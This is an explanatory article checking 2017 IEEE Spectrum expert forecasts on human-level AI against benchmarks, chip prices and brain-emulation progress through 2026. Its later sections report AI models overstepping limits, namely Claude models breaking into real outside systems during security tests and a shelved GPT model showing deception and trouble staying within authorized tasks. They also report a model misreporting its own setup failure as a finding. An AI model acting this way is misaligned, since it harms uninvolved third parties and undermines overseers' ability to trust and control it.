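# IEEE Spectrum's 2017 expert predictions on human-level AI, checked against progress to December 2026

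## What IEEE Spectrum asked in 2017 and what the experts answered

*Human-Level AI Is Right Around the Corner—or Hundreds of Years Away* (2017) collects short answers from technologists and writers to the question of when computers will be as capable as the human brain. It appeared in IEEE Spectrum, the magazine of the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers, a professional association. A machine that matches people in all areas is usually called human-level AI or artificial general intelligence (AGI), though people define these terms differently. The inventor Ray Kurzweil expected such computers by 2029, while the roboticist Rodney Brooks thought they might take many hundreds of years.

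Forecasts like these are about as old as computing. *The errors, insights and lessons of famous AI predictions* (Armstrong, Sotala and ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2014) starts with Alan Turing's 1950 estimate that by 2000 machines would pass his conversation test 30% of the time. It found that the dates in later forecasts varied widely and showed no sign of converging, and that experts' dates looked no different from non-experts'.

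The 2017 feature was part of a special issue on copying the brain. In the introduction, *Can We Copy the Brain?*, Zorpette (2017) complained that computers could beat people at old games but still could not talk with us easily, anticipate our needs or find their way reliably around the world. The editors were mainly interested in neuromorphic computing (hardware and software modelled on the nervous system), which probably explains why they asked about "the brain" and not about, say, jobs. Another article in the issue, IEEE Spectrum's *What intelligent machines need to learn from the Neocortex* (2017), predicted that brain science and AI would combine over the next 20 years to produce a new epoch of intelligent machines. Nine years earlier the magazine had devoted an issue to the singularity, which Zorpette and Horgan (2008), in *The Singularity*, describe as a runaway process in which machines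 smarter than people build still smarter ones.

### The questions and the answers

The editors had three standard questions. The first was "When will we have computers as capable as the brain?" The second was how brainlike computers would change the world, and the third was whether the person had any qualms about a future with computers of human-level intelligence or more. The editors varied the questions for some experts. They asked the philosopher Nick Bostrom for his "biggest qualms", which assumed he had some, and asked the psychologist Gary Marcus an extra question about machine learning. Ruchir Puri of IBM answered only the first question. Carver Mead, an emeritus professor at Caltech, answered only the third, so he gave no date.

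The index at the top of the web page lists ten names, but the page has answers from only nine people. The tenth name, Henry Markram, the neuroscientist behind a large European attempt to simulate the brain, has no entry, so the feature contains no forecast of his to check. Futurism's *Experts Weigh in on AI and the Singularity* (2017), a summary written just after the issue came out, also has nine contributors, so his answers were probably missing online from the start.

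The table gives the answers to the first question as IEEE Spectrum printed them, with years counted from 2017.

| Speaker | Role in 2017 | Words used | Implied years | What he or she was predicting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil | Cofounder and chancellor, Singularity University | "match and then quickly exceed human capabilities" | By 2029 | Machines at least equal to people in every area where people still led in 2017 |
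| Jürgen Schmidhuber | Scientific director, Swiss AI Lab IDSIA | "Soon" | None given | Cheap devices with the raw computing power of a brain |
| Gary Marcus | Professor of psychology, New York University | "could still be 20 to 50 years" | 2037 to 2067 | Reading, comprehension and reasoning about new situations, as fluent as a person's |
| Nick Bostrom | Author of *Superintelligence* | "within a small number of decades seems credible" | No exact years | Human-level AI, without a definition |
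| Martine Rothblatt | Founder of the Terasem Movement, which promotes transhumanism | "In the 21st century" | By 2100 | The magazine's question as it stood |
| Robin Hanson | Author of *The Age of Em* | "Within a century or so if we manage to achieve brain emulations" | By about 2117 with emulations; 2217 to 2417 without | Computers as capable as brains |
| Rodney Brooks | Chairman and CTO, Rethink Robotics | "well over 100 years" | After 2117 | Computers or robots recognizably as intelligent and as conscious as humans |
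| Rodney Brooks | (same) | "Maybe in 50 to 100 years" | 2067 to 2117 | The same, at the level of dogs |
| Ruchir Puri | Chief architect, IBM Watson | "it will be a while" | None given | Traits such as caring, empathy and ingenuity |
| Carver Mead | Professor emeritus, California Institute of Technology | No answer | None | Nothing dated |

### Different things under one question

Comparing these dates doesn't show which expert comes closest, because they mostly refer to different events.

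Of the experts who gave a near date, Kurzweil made the prediction that is hardest to meet. It covers every area in which people were still ahead in 2017, so on a strict reading it fails if people still lead in even one. He did not say whether those areas include manual work, and the verdict could depend on whether they do.

Marcus set a much less demanding standard, which a machine with no body could fully meet. He pointed out that computers already beat brains at arithmetic and memory, and his estimate of 20 to 50 years applies only to reading and reasoning. He also claimed that the techniques of 2017 were too weak for the hard problems in language and common sense, and that the techniques that solved them would perhaps be "fairly different". Either this claim or his timeline could be right without the other.

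Schmidhuber's "soon" is about hardware. He said computing had become roughly ten times cheaper every five years since Konrad Zuse built the first working program-controlled computer, which managed about one operation per second. Over 75 years, that makes fifteen tenfold steps, so by 2017 the same money bought about 10¹⁵ operations per second. Bostrom, in the same feature, put the cortex at perhaps 10¹⁶ or 10¹⁸. On those figures, a machine at Zuse's price would match the brain's computing power between 2022 and 2032. Schmidhuber did not make this calculation himself, and his own ceiling for the brain was higher. He allowed all 10 billion human brains together at most 10³⁰ operations per second, or 10²⁰ each, which moves the date to about 2042. The estimates for computing power alone therefore span about twenty years, and more if "cheap" means cheaper than Zuse's machine. They also leave out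 software. Bostrom thought that rough equivalence in hardware should not take too long, but that progress in algorithms was harder to predict, with great uncertainty in both directions.

Brooks rewrote the question before answering it, adding robots and consciousness. There is no agreed test for consciousness, and his word "recognizably" seems to leave the judgment to observers. In an essay that September, Brooks (2017) described AGI as the attempt to build autonomous agents that operate much like beings in the world, and wrote that the recent successes of AI were nothing like this. A program that read and reasoned as well as any person would satisfy Marcus but not Brooks. Brooks had been more concrete in 2008, in the same issue as Zorpette and Horgan, where he listed four abilities that any true AGI would need: the object recognition of a 2-year-old, the language of a 4-year-old, the dexterity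 of a 6-year-old and the social understanding of an 8-year-old. He thought then that a machine with all four might take 10 years, or 100, whereas his 2017 answer gives a much later date and no such list.

Hanson, an economist, expected computers as capable as brains to be cheaper than brains, and so to displace them in almost all job tasks. His shorter date depends on brain emulation, a computer model that copies a particular brain closely enough to behave as that brain would. His longer date extrapolates from past progress. In *AI Progress Estimate*, he guessed that AI had covered 5 to 10% of the distance to human level in twenty years, at least in the part of the field he knew best. At that rate, the whole distance would take 200 to 400 years. He informally asked other researchers the same question, and AI Impacts' *Hanson AI Expert Survey* records that they generally estimated less than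 10% for their own subfields, with only one of them seeing any acceleration. The 200 to 400 year estimate assumes a constant pace, so faster progress would shorten it.

Puri's standard is the oddest of the set because he mentioned the brain's small size and energy efficiency as well as empathy and ingenuity. A data centre that outperformed every human expert might still not meet it.

The experts made further forecasts in answer to the other two questions. Hanson thought the economy might double every month, with humans retired and living off their capital. Brooks expected most baby boomers to have robotic devices at home within 20 years to help them stay independent as they age. Schmidhuber foresaw self-replicating robot factories in the asteroid belt. Rothblatt foresaw computerized versions of people who would insist, after their bodies died, that they were still alive. When asked about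 qualms, Bostrom named "scalable control", the problem of keeping an AI acting as intended however intelligent it becomes. Marcus worried more about machines having too much power than about their being too smart. Kurzweil's plan for safety was to merge with the machines. Rothblatt had no qualms because she thought there was no market for a bad robot. Brooks had none either, because he thought nobody could say anything sensible about a world more than a century away. Mead said that people had always predicted new technology would end society and had always been wrong.

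### How the press read it

Crowder (2017), in a short notice for the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists*, accurately described the experts' beliefs as "all over the lot", ranging from 2029 to many hundreds of years away. Futurism's summary made two sceptical forecasts sound earlier than they were. It reported that Brooks expected computers as capable as the brain in 50 to 100 years, but he gave that figure for dogs and well over 100 years for humans. It also reported that Hanson expected them within the 21st century, but he wrote "a century or so", which runs to about 2117, and only on condition that brain emulation succeeds.

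Moving those two allowed the article to close with the claim that "there was no dispute about the most important point", that the singularity was coming and was closer than we think. But Spectrum's editors had not asked about the singularity, and the word appears in the feature only in the name of Kurzweil's university. The closest question they did ask drew answers ranging from 12 to 400 years. Anyone who relied on this summary for the experts' 2017 views would therefore judge the wrong forecasts.

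The magazine had oversimplified an expert's answer before. Its 2008 issue included a chart of who believed what, and Bostrom complained that it marked him as a "true believer" who expected the singularity within 30 years, even though it correctly quoted him as giving superintelligence less than a 50% chance by 2033.

### How to score forecasts like these

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published a list of dated predictions on his blog, labelling some "BY" a year and others "NET" a year, meaning no earlier than that year. In *predictions scorecard*, he counts a "BY 2018" prediction as right if the event happened in 2018, and a "NET 2019" prediction as right if it had not happened by the end of 2018. These rules suit the whole group's predictions.

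A working machine could confirm Kurzweil's "by" forecast early, but nobody can refute it until its date passes. Brooks's "not before" forecast would be refuted by a single working machine before its date, and can be confirmed only when that date arrives. The lack of a decisive machine as of 2026 therefore doesn't confirm Brooks's forecast, though each year without one makes Kurzweil's harder to fulfil.

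Marcus wrote that it "could" still be 20 to 50 years, so strictly speaking an early arrival wouldn't contradict him, although his range looks like a prediction of "not before 2037" and "by 2067". Armstrong and colleagues advise looking for the most reasonable version of a claim that evidence could refute, without exaggerating or weakening it to suit one's side. For Marcus, that version is presumably that arrival between 2037 and 2067 was most likely. Fluent machine reading and reasoning before 2037 would then count against him, but less than against someone who had ruled it out.

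Hanson's answer needs different treatment because it is conditional. Armstrong and colleagues count "if X, then Y" as a valid but narrower prediction. If human-level AI came in the 2030s without any brain emulation, his estimate of two to four centuries would be badly wrong. A defender could still reply that emulation might come later, and that "within a century or so" would then hold. But that defense would ignore his reasoning, since the long estimate was his view of how fast ordinary AI research moves.

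Answers such as "soon", "a while" and "a small number of decades" are even harder to check. Muehlhauser (2019), in *How Feasible Is Long-range Forecasting?*, reviewed old long-range forecasts and found many that no one could judge right or wrong. For example, a 1964 forecast of "sophisticated, high-IQ machines" by 2000 leaves unclear whether a program that plays superb chess and does nothing else would count. By contrast, a 1972 forecast that carbon dioxide would reach 380 parts per million by 2000 is clear enough to check. Even the Spectrum answers with firm dates partly share the 1964 forecast's problem, because they don't define the predicted event precisely.

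Even carefully worded predictions can be disputed. In *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions*, Brooks (2026) describes a category he had to add for things that look like what he said would take longer but, in his view, are not what everyone had promised. His example is the Waymo robotaxi, which carries passengers without a driver but can receive instructions from remote staff. A reader may suspect a forecaster who adds such a category of changing the criteria afterward. The same argument is bound to arise over "as capable as the brain", for which nobody set criteria in the first place.

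The feature can't show how well calibrated its contributors were. Calibration is the match between how sure forecasters say they are and how often they turn out to be right. As Muehlhauser points out, someone who is right half the time has done well if the stated confidence was 50%, and badly if it was 90%. Spectrum didn't ask for probabilities, and no contributor gave one. It could have done what Martin Ford did for a 2018 book published by Packt, when he asked each interviewee for the year by which AGI would have at least a 50% chance of existing. Eighteen gave a year and five declined. Even with probabilities, though, one forecast per person is too few to measure anyone's calibration. The editors also picked the contributors by hand, so the spread of dates doesn't show what the field believed. Because the guesses spanned four centuries, at least one was likely to land near the truth by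 luck.

As of December 2026, none of the deadlines has passed. Kurzweil's "by 2029" comes first, about two years away if it means the start of that year and three if it means the end. The next date is 2037, when Brooks's 20 years for robotic devices in baby boomers' homes run out and Marcus's range begins.

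## Tests of reading, reasoning and safe behaviour

Marcus predicted that in 20 to 50 years machines would read and reason about novel situations "as fluently as people can". This is the easiest forecast to check against test results, because researchers regularly measure these abilities.

He was right that the techniques of 2017 were too weak. Programs were approaching human scores on SQuAD, a popular reading test in which the answer to each question is a phrase from a Wikipedia paragraph. But in July 2017, Jia and Liang's *Adversarial Examples for Evaluating Reading Comprehension Systems* showed that adding one irrelevant sentence to each paragraph cut the average score of sixteen published programs from 75% to 36%. The programs seem to have relied more on matching words than on understanding the text.

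Better techniques arrived in June 2017, the month of the Spectrum feature, when Vaswani and colleagues at Google published *Attention Is All You Need*. The paper introduced the transformer, the neural network design behind today's large language models, which learn from very large amounts of text.

### Novel problems and easy ones

The closest thing to a direct test of "novel situations" is ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark (a fixed set of tasks with a scoring rule) of small turn-based games. Players are told neither the rules nor the goal, so they have to explore, work out what counts as winning, and then plan. The ARC Prize Foundation tried the games on about 500 members of the public before releasing them in March 2026, and people could solve every one. The language models of that spring solved almost nothing. The blogger ddxgz, in *ARC-AGI-3 shows there is still a huge gap*, recorded scores of 0.43%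 for OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7.

Those scores were out of date within months. GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% in one setup and 99.9% in another, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Faisal (2026) reported in *ARC Prize 2026* that its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 70.3% and 100%. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 led the first setup with 81.2%.

The two setups differ in what the model keeps between moves. In the standard setup, which is the same for every company, it keeps only the notes it writes. In the other, the surrounding software also keeps the model's hidden reasoning and condenses long histories. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that with the second setup an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. The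 second setup seems fairer for a comparison with people, who don't have to write down their thoughts between moves to keep them. The staff of ARC Prize still think a future AGI should manage with the notes alone.

They had also expected people to keep playing more efficiently than the models, that is, with fewer actions. With its reasoning preserved, GPT-6 Astra used fewer actions than the median successful human player on 96% of levels. ARC Prize nevertheless declined to call this AGI, because the games have fixed mechanics and definite goals, which the real world lacks. Marcus could make the same objection, but it is much weaker than the one he could have made in the spring, when the models could hardly play at all.

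These games also bear on Marcus's guess that the successful techniques would be "perhaps fairly different". He has argued for many years that neural networks need to be combined with explicit symbols and rules. GPT-6 Astra wrote game mechanics as logical rules in its own shorthand. When the testers let it run code, it built a maze solver, then added separate programs for combat and for moving patrols. This looks rather like what Marcus had in mind, except that a language model produced the symbols by itself, so his guess was about half right.

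Google researchers looked for failures on questions that people find easy. *Humanity’s First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) contains 544 such questions, including one that asks how many of the coffee mugs at the front of a picture have no steam rising from them. The questions come in groups of four, an original and three close variants. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try, but averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and variants. GPT-6.2 Astra did best, at 92.4%, according to Faisal (2026), in *Google DeepMind's 'Humanity's First Exam' Asks AI the Easiest Questions*.

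Requiring four correct answers in a row accounts for part of that drop. Someone who is right 97% of the time, and whose mistakes are random, will get four questions in a row right only about 89% of the time. Kelly and colleagues also kept an original question only if at least one of five models had failed it at least once in four tries, so the exam is made up of questions that models are known to get wrong. And they aimed for tasks that most people can complete, which doesn't mean people would complete them every time. The gap between models and people may therefore be smaller than it appears from the 86% figure.

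Errors in visual perception accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and giving models more time to reason helped much less with perception than with text. Marcus's 2017 forecast was about reading, so visual errors, such as miscounting mugs, give it little support.

The research group Epoch AI tried to hand its own work over to AI models. Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, describe the first round, which used six models and 11 tasks, from designing graphics to drafting short research articles. In *We tried to automate Epoch*, Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026) graded the results by the standards they apply to colleagues, and the two leading models met 65% of the requirements on average. In one failure, GPT-6 Astra ran a pilot experiment on other models and set their output limit too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented these blanks as a key finding about what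 the models could do, whereas a person who understood the experiment would have suspected the setup first.

*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports a second round in November, in which again none of six models met the employee standard on any task. Claude Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%, although the two roughly tie on Epoch's combined index of benchmarks. The models tended to stick with their first attempt, and they preferred their own output to better human work. Epoch drops tasks that models can do, so the set is getting harder. For example, Epoch removed a simple charting task after Claude Fable 5.1 began to produce acceptable charts on most first tries, and now partly automates that step.

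People also learn on the job, which models did badly until recently. In *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans*, Ou had models play the same board game ten times, and three of the newest were the first to improve substantially.

On this evidence, Marcus's estimate of 20 to 50 years looks too long for reading and for reasoning about well-defined new problems, where the best models match or beat ordinary people after nine years. It still looks defensible for open-ended work, in which a machine has to notice that its own result makes no sense. Marcus didn't separate these abilities in his 2017 answer, so whether his estimate was right depends on which of them he meant by "as fluently as people can".

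### Marcus's bet

At the end of 2024 Marcus set a much more exact standard in a bet with Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, on what AI would be able to do by the end of 2027. They chose ten tasks, and a panel of judges will decide how many of them AI systems can perform. If the total is eight or more, Marcus will give $2,000 to a charity Brundage picks; otherwise, Brundage will give $20,000 to one Marcus picks.

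Seven of the tasks are things that a competent person or professional can do, or nearly:

- follow a new film and answer questions about its plot and characters
- do the same for a new novel
- write short biographies without inventing anything
- learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours
- write persuasive legal briefs that cite only real cases
- write over 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description
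- convert any published mathematical proof into a form that a computer can check

The other three require an AI to write Pulitzer-worthy books, write Oscar-worthy screenplays and make Nobel-worthy scientific discoveries, all with little or no human involvement.

Brundage loses if AI fails more than two tasks, so he cannot win unless it does at least one of the three prize-level tasks. At those stakes, the bet was worth taking on money alone only if he was at least about 91% confident of winning (10 chances in 11). In January 2025 the 54 forecasters on Metaculus' *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83% chance of winning, even though users of the same site gave AI a 99% chance of reliably answering questions about a novel before 2030, and a 90% chance of converting arbitrary proofs.

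Some of the easier tasks, most clearly games, now look close to being achieved. Besides the ARC results, Mantell and Stewart note that in six months the best models went from struggling with the strategy game Slay the Spire to winning over 90% of runs at its basic difficulty.

The best candidate for a prize-level result came on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis found with the company's model Claude. This 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed was probably the most famous open problem in mathematics. The proof is 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step, and Lean's community certified it the next day in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). The result is also strong evidence that AI can convert proofs into formal language, although the bet requires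 this for arbitrary proofs from the literature.

One could argue that it shouldn't count as the discovery because there is no Nobel Prize in mathematics, but that seems a quibble, since the criterion is about calibre. The extent of human involvement is a more serious problem. Alpöge described guiding the approach until Claude pulled far ahead near the end, and the judges would have to decide whether that counts as "little or no" involvement. Brundage has another year to find a clearer case.

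Marcus could win this bet even if his 2017 forecast was too pessimistic. An AI could read as fluently as people do without being able to write a Pulitzer-winning book, which almost nobody can do. The bet tests his later view that current AI is a long way from the best human minds, so it should not be used to judge his original forecast.

### Kurzweil's 2029, area by area

Mathematics is the clearest success so far among the areas Kurzweil's claim has to cover. People had worked on the Riemann hypothesis for 167 years, and Faisal also mentions OpenAI's proof about a version of the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. People no longer seem better than AI at proving theorems, although a mathematician still helped steer the Riemann work.

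The best evidence on medical diagnosis is a study in *Science* that Microsoft AI described in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). Microsoft AI's system and a group of generalist physicians worked through simulated cases by asking questions and ordering tests. On very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*, the system was right 83% of the time, compared with 36% for physicians with reference materials. Generalists would normally refer such cases to a specialist, but the system also led on more typical emergency cases, by 80% to 47%. The study did not test the physical side of the job, such as examining a patient or noticing that one is hiding something.

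AI is much further from matching people at professional work. The Remote Labor Index consists of freelance projects in fields such as architecture, animation and data analysis, and human judges compare each AI result with the one a paid professional delivered. When the index came out, the best AI system matched or beat the professional on 2.5% of projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for the later Claude Fable 5. Kan, Megalaa and Patel (2026) found in *GDPx* that the best model scored 12% on a newer benchmark of tasks from 11 fields, including chip design, law and finance. They built the benchmark to be hard for the best models, so the score doesn't measure how far those models are behind professionals. AI does better at routine office work on a computer. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra scored 72.6% on OSWorld 2.0, a benchmark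 of such tasks, at about 40 minutes per task.

Visual perception is the strangest remaining gap, since small children do it well and it was one of the first areas in which neural networks became famous. Errors on Humanity's First Exam are no longer common, but they involve details such as the colour of the third letter in a neon sign.

Performance is uneven even within computing. Lee, in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering*, found that the model set a record in mathematics but trailed Claude Fable 5.1 in software. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, reports that the business professor Ethan Mollick has called Claude Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, or "jagged AGI". This unevenness is the whole difficulty for Kurzweil's prediction, which requires human-level performance in every area. AI still has to reach that level in professional judgment and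 vision, and possibly in manual work. But the two or three years left are a long time at the current pace, and the prediction looks much stronger than most readers in 2017 would have expected.

### Empathy and ingenuity

Puri's traits are harder to test, but researchers have tried to test empathy. In *Third-party evaluators perceive AI as more compassionate than expert humans* (2025), Ovsyannikova, de Mello and Inzlicht had people rate written replies to descriptions of personal experiences. The raters found the AI replies more compassionate than the human ones, including those by trained crisis responders. But the raters were onlookers, and a person in distress may feel differently. In *Comparing the value of perceived human versus AI-generated empathy* (2025), Rubin and colleagues found across nine studies that people judged replies more empathic and supportive when they believed a human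 had written them.

Machines can write text that people recognize as empathetic. If Puri meant that a machine would actually care about someone, blind comparisons cannot show whether he was right, and he gave no other way to tell.

The idea that ingenuity is unique to humans has held up less well. It is hard to see how anyone could prove the Riemann hypothesis without ingenuity. But Hong found that models given research tasks mostly reused existing ideas, and the ARC Prize Foundation is designing its next test, due in early 2027, around inventing new ones. Puri predicted only that these traits "might prove to be elusive to machines for a long time", and ingenuity in mathematics eluded them for at most nine years after that.

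### Friendly by selection, or hard to control

Rothblatt expected machines to be "overwhelmingly friendly" because she trusted the market, where people would select the friendly ones. Bostrom feared that our ability to control machines would not keep up with their intelligence.

*OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (Reuters, September 2026) described something close to the selection that Rothblatt had in mind. OpenAI had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October but held it back after it fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. The reported problems included more deception and trouble staying within authorized tasks. A later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, came out in November.

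This case gives some support to both Rothblatt and Bostrom. As Rothblatt predicted, a bad product did not reach the market. But the developer's own testers rejected it before any customer had a choice, and they could do so only because their tests caught the problem. The need for this testing supports Bostrom, since a leading company tried to build a well-behaved model and produced one that behaved badly.

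Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) is harder to reconcile with Rothblatt's prediction. In four incidents, Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation but had mistakenly connected them to the internet. Anthropic judged that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and had pursued their tasks recklessly, but it found no attempt to hide what they had done.

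The people whose systems the models entered were not Anthropic's customers. Competition discourages products that harm their buyers, but it works much less reliably when the harm falls on someone else, which is why cars also needed emissions laws. A model that pursues its task too hard may even appeal to the person who set the task, a possibility Rothblatt's argument does not address.

The two episodes show that the control problem already exists, at a level of ability well below the one Bostrom was worried about. They don't show that he was right about the larger problem of control at "arbitrarily high levels" of intelligence, because two episodes within a few months can't establish whether failures become more common as models improve. Human error in the setup also played a large part in the Anthropic incidents. Mead's optimism rested on a century in which technology did more good than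 harm, and these episodes are too small to overturn it.

### What a score can show about matching people

On many tests, the human level is below 100%. For *PsycheMME* (2026), a benchmark of social understanding in videos, five people each answered 300 of the questions, and together they got 85% right. A model that scored 86% there would be ahead of them, but the same score on a test of counting mugs would probably be below the human level. A model's score can show whether it has matched people only if people have answered the same questions under the same conditions.

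Answer keys can also be wrong. *The Answer Is Not the Argument* (2026) describes a close review of 99 physics questions from Humanity's Last Exam, a well-known set of 2,500 expert-level questions. The official answer to 16 of the 99 was incorrect or physically impossible. A model that answered all 99 correctly would therefore score about 84% on those questions, and a higher score would require matching some of the incorrect official answers.

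The choice of tasks can make models look better or worse than they are. Hong and colleagues point out that benchmarks favour work that is easy to grade, and that developers sometimes train models for the test, both of which make models look better. Humanity's Last Exam makes them look worse because it collects questions that models had already failed.

A good test score is decent evidence that a model can do the same kind of task, at the same length and with the same supporting software, but weak evidence that it can do a whole job. Hanson's forecast was about computers displacing brains in almost all job tasks. To check it, one would want to watch a model work for the same employer for a year, with nobody choosing the tasks in advance.

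## Computing prices, brain simulation, robots and jobs

Several of the 2017 forecasts depend on things that language model tests can't measure, such as the price of computing or what a robot can do in a home kitchen. Schmidhuber's is the easiest to check. He said computing gets about ten times cheaper every five years, and readers can compare that with chip prices since then.

### Ten times cheaper every five years

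A tenfold increase in five years means a dollar buys about 58% more computing each year. Over the nine and a half years from June 2017 to December 2026, that compounds to a factor of about 80.

The real gain looks somewhat smaller. Epoch AI divided the combined performance of the AI chips sold in each quarter by the money spent on them, and found that since 2023 a dollar has bought about 49% more computing performance each year, after inflation. The margin of error runs from 36% to 66%, which includes Schmidhuber's 58%. Epoch also compared NVIDIA's P100, from 2016, with its GB300, which buyers began to receive in 2025. The GB300 costs about 5.5 times as much and does roughly 200 times the work, so it provides about 37 times as much computing per dollar. Schmidhuber's rule gives a 63-fold gain for those nine years.

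The answer depends a good deal on the period and on what one counts. Value for money barely improved between early 2023 and mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's next generation. Rahman (2024) estimated a much lower rate in *Performance per Dollar Improves Around 30% Each Year*. At that rate, the gain since the Spectrum feature would be only 12-fold. Part of the difference may come from server costs, which Epoch AI included in an older series but leaves out of the 49% figure. Schmidhuber's rule was probably too fast for this decade, though not by much for a rule of thumb that goes back to the 1940s.

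The price of a given level of AI performance has fallen far faster than the price of chips. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, tracked the cheapest way to reach a given score on five benchmarks and found that the cost fell 13-fold a year. For example, scoring 75% on a PhD-level science exam cost about 30 cents a question in January 2025, using OpenAI's o3. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna matched that score for 0.04 cents a question. At Epoch's rate, chip prices fell by less than half over that time, so nearly all of the 725-fold drop must have come from better models and from companies cutting their prices.

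The 13-fold figure averages very different rates. Roodman and Bye found that costs fall about 75-fold a year when a level of performance is new, and less than 5-fold a year two years later. *The Price of Progress* (2025) cites earlier estimates that range from about 3-fold to 1,000-fold a year, depending on the benchmark and the level of performance. Schmidhuber's claim was about operations per dollar, and on that measure he was, if anything, slightly too optimistic. He would seem far too cautious only if his claim were judged by the fall in the cost of a given level of performance.

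### How much computing a brain needs

Whether hardware has caught up with the brain depends on which estimate of the brain's computing power is used. Bostrom's estimate of 10¹⁶ to 10¹⁸ operations a second covers only part of the brain, and Schmidhuber's 10²⁰ is an upper limit, so the two don't contradict each other. But Schmidhuber's figure is 100 to 10,000 times Bostrom's, a gap that would take 10 to 20 years to close on Schmidhuber's own trend.

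Carlsmith (2020) consulted more than 30 experts for *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* and compared several ways of estimating the answer. One estimates the computing needed to model the brain's mechanisms in enough detail to reproduce what the brain does. Another starts from a part that computers can already imitate, such as the retina, and scales up. A third uses the brain's energy budget to set a limit, since physics requires a minimum amount of energy for certain computing steps. Carlsmith concluded that 10¹⁵ operations a second was more likely than not enough, given the right software, and that there was less than a 10% chance of needing more than 10²¹. These are rough estimates, as Carlsmith stressed, and neuroscientists don't agree on them.

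The table shows the hardware each estimate implies. Prices cover only the chips, at Epoch's average for late 2025. The last two columns are based on NVIDIA's stated peak speed for its new Rubin chip and on a 100-megawatt site that holds 40,000 of these chips. All figures assume 16-bit arithmetic.

| Estimate | Operations per second | Price of chips | Rubin chips | Power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Carlsmith, probably enough | 10¹⁵ | About $10,000 | A quarter of one | 0.6 kilowatts |
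| Bostrom, low figure for the cortex | 10¹⁶ | About $100,000 | 2.5 | 6 kilowatts |
| Bostrom, high figure for the cortex | 10¹⁸ | About $10 million | 250 | 600 kilowatts |
| Schmidhuber, ceiling for one brain | 10²⁰ | About $1 billion | 25,000 | 60 megawatts |

Existing machines already reach all of these figures. Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) puts the largest known data centre, SpaceXAI's Colossus 2 in Memphis, at the equivalent of 1.5 million of NVIDIA's older H100 chips. That is about 1.5 × 10²¹ operations a second, above even Carlsmith's outer limit. Schmidhuber also predicted that the devices would be cheap. He was right if Carlsmith's estimate is used, since the chips needed to match a brain cost about as much as a used car. They cost a billion dollars at Schmidhuber's own ceiling, which he may have meant generously.

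These results also depend on numerical precision. NVIDIA rates a Rubin chip at 5 × 10¹⁶ operations a second with 4-bit numbers, which are precise enough for running many trained models. That is about 12 times its 16-bit speed. Nobody knows which precision gives the fairer comparison with a neuron. The brain still uses less power, as Puri said it would for a long time. It runs on about 20 watts, and the hardware in the table's first row draws 30 times that.

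Computing power alone doesn't determine ability, and 2017 offers good evidence of this. That May, NVIDIA announced the V100, a chip that Carlsmith rates at about 10¹⁴ operations a second and $10,000. Ten of them would have supplied the 10¹⁵ operations a second that are probably enough to match a brain, yet one irrelevant sentence could still make the best reading programs fail. The missing part was the software, which takes far more computing to train than to run. Carlsmith cites a program that needs about 10¹⁰ operations to label a picture but took about 10¹⁹ to train. Memory also matters, because a fast chip sits idle if its data doesn't arrive in time.

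Hardware mattered a great deal, mostly through training. Epoch AI estimates that the computing used to train leading language models has grown 5-fold a year since 2020, far faster than chips became cheaper, because companies bought many more chips. Comparing one device with one brain does not account for this growth in the number of chips used.

### Copying a brain

Hanson's shorter estimate of about a century applies only if researchers manage to emulate brains. Markram, the neuroscientist whose answer is missing from the feature, was far more confident in a 2009 TED talk in Oxford, where he said it was possible to build a human brain within ten years. The Human Brain Project, the European programme that grew out of his plans, began in 2013 and cost about €600 million. Hundreds of neuroscientists signed an open letter criticizing its direction in 2014, and Markram lost the leadership soon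 afterwards. By the time the project ended in September 2023, it had produced detailed brain atlases and shared software but had not simulated a human brain.

Researchers have made more progress with small animals. The Allen Institute's *How far are we from a human brain simulation* describes the advance from a complete wiring map of a worm's brain to one of an adult fruit fly's, which has about 140,000 neurons. A human brain has about 600,000 times as many. The institute also helped to map part of a mouse's visual cortex. The map, published in 2025, covers about a cubic millimetre, or roughly 0.2% of the mouse brain.

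Simulations can be much larger than maps, which makes them easy to misread. In November 2025, a team from Japan and the United States simulated a mouse cortex of nearly 10 million neurons on the supercomputer Fugaku. The team built the simulation from general data about mouse cells and their connections, so it models a typical cortex rather than emulating a particular mouse's.

Brain simulation is held back mostly by a lack of data. According to the *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (2025), no one has recorded the full brain of any organism at the level of single neurons, not even the worm's, which has only about 300. A wiring map shows which cells connect, but not how strongly each one responds or how it changes with experience. *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched* describes a widening gap between these maps and the recordings of activity needed to show what the wiring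 does. According to the report, a faithful copy of the brain of an animal with under a million neurons might be possible within the decade, for a few hundred million dollars at most.

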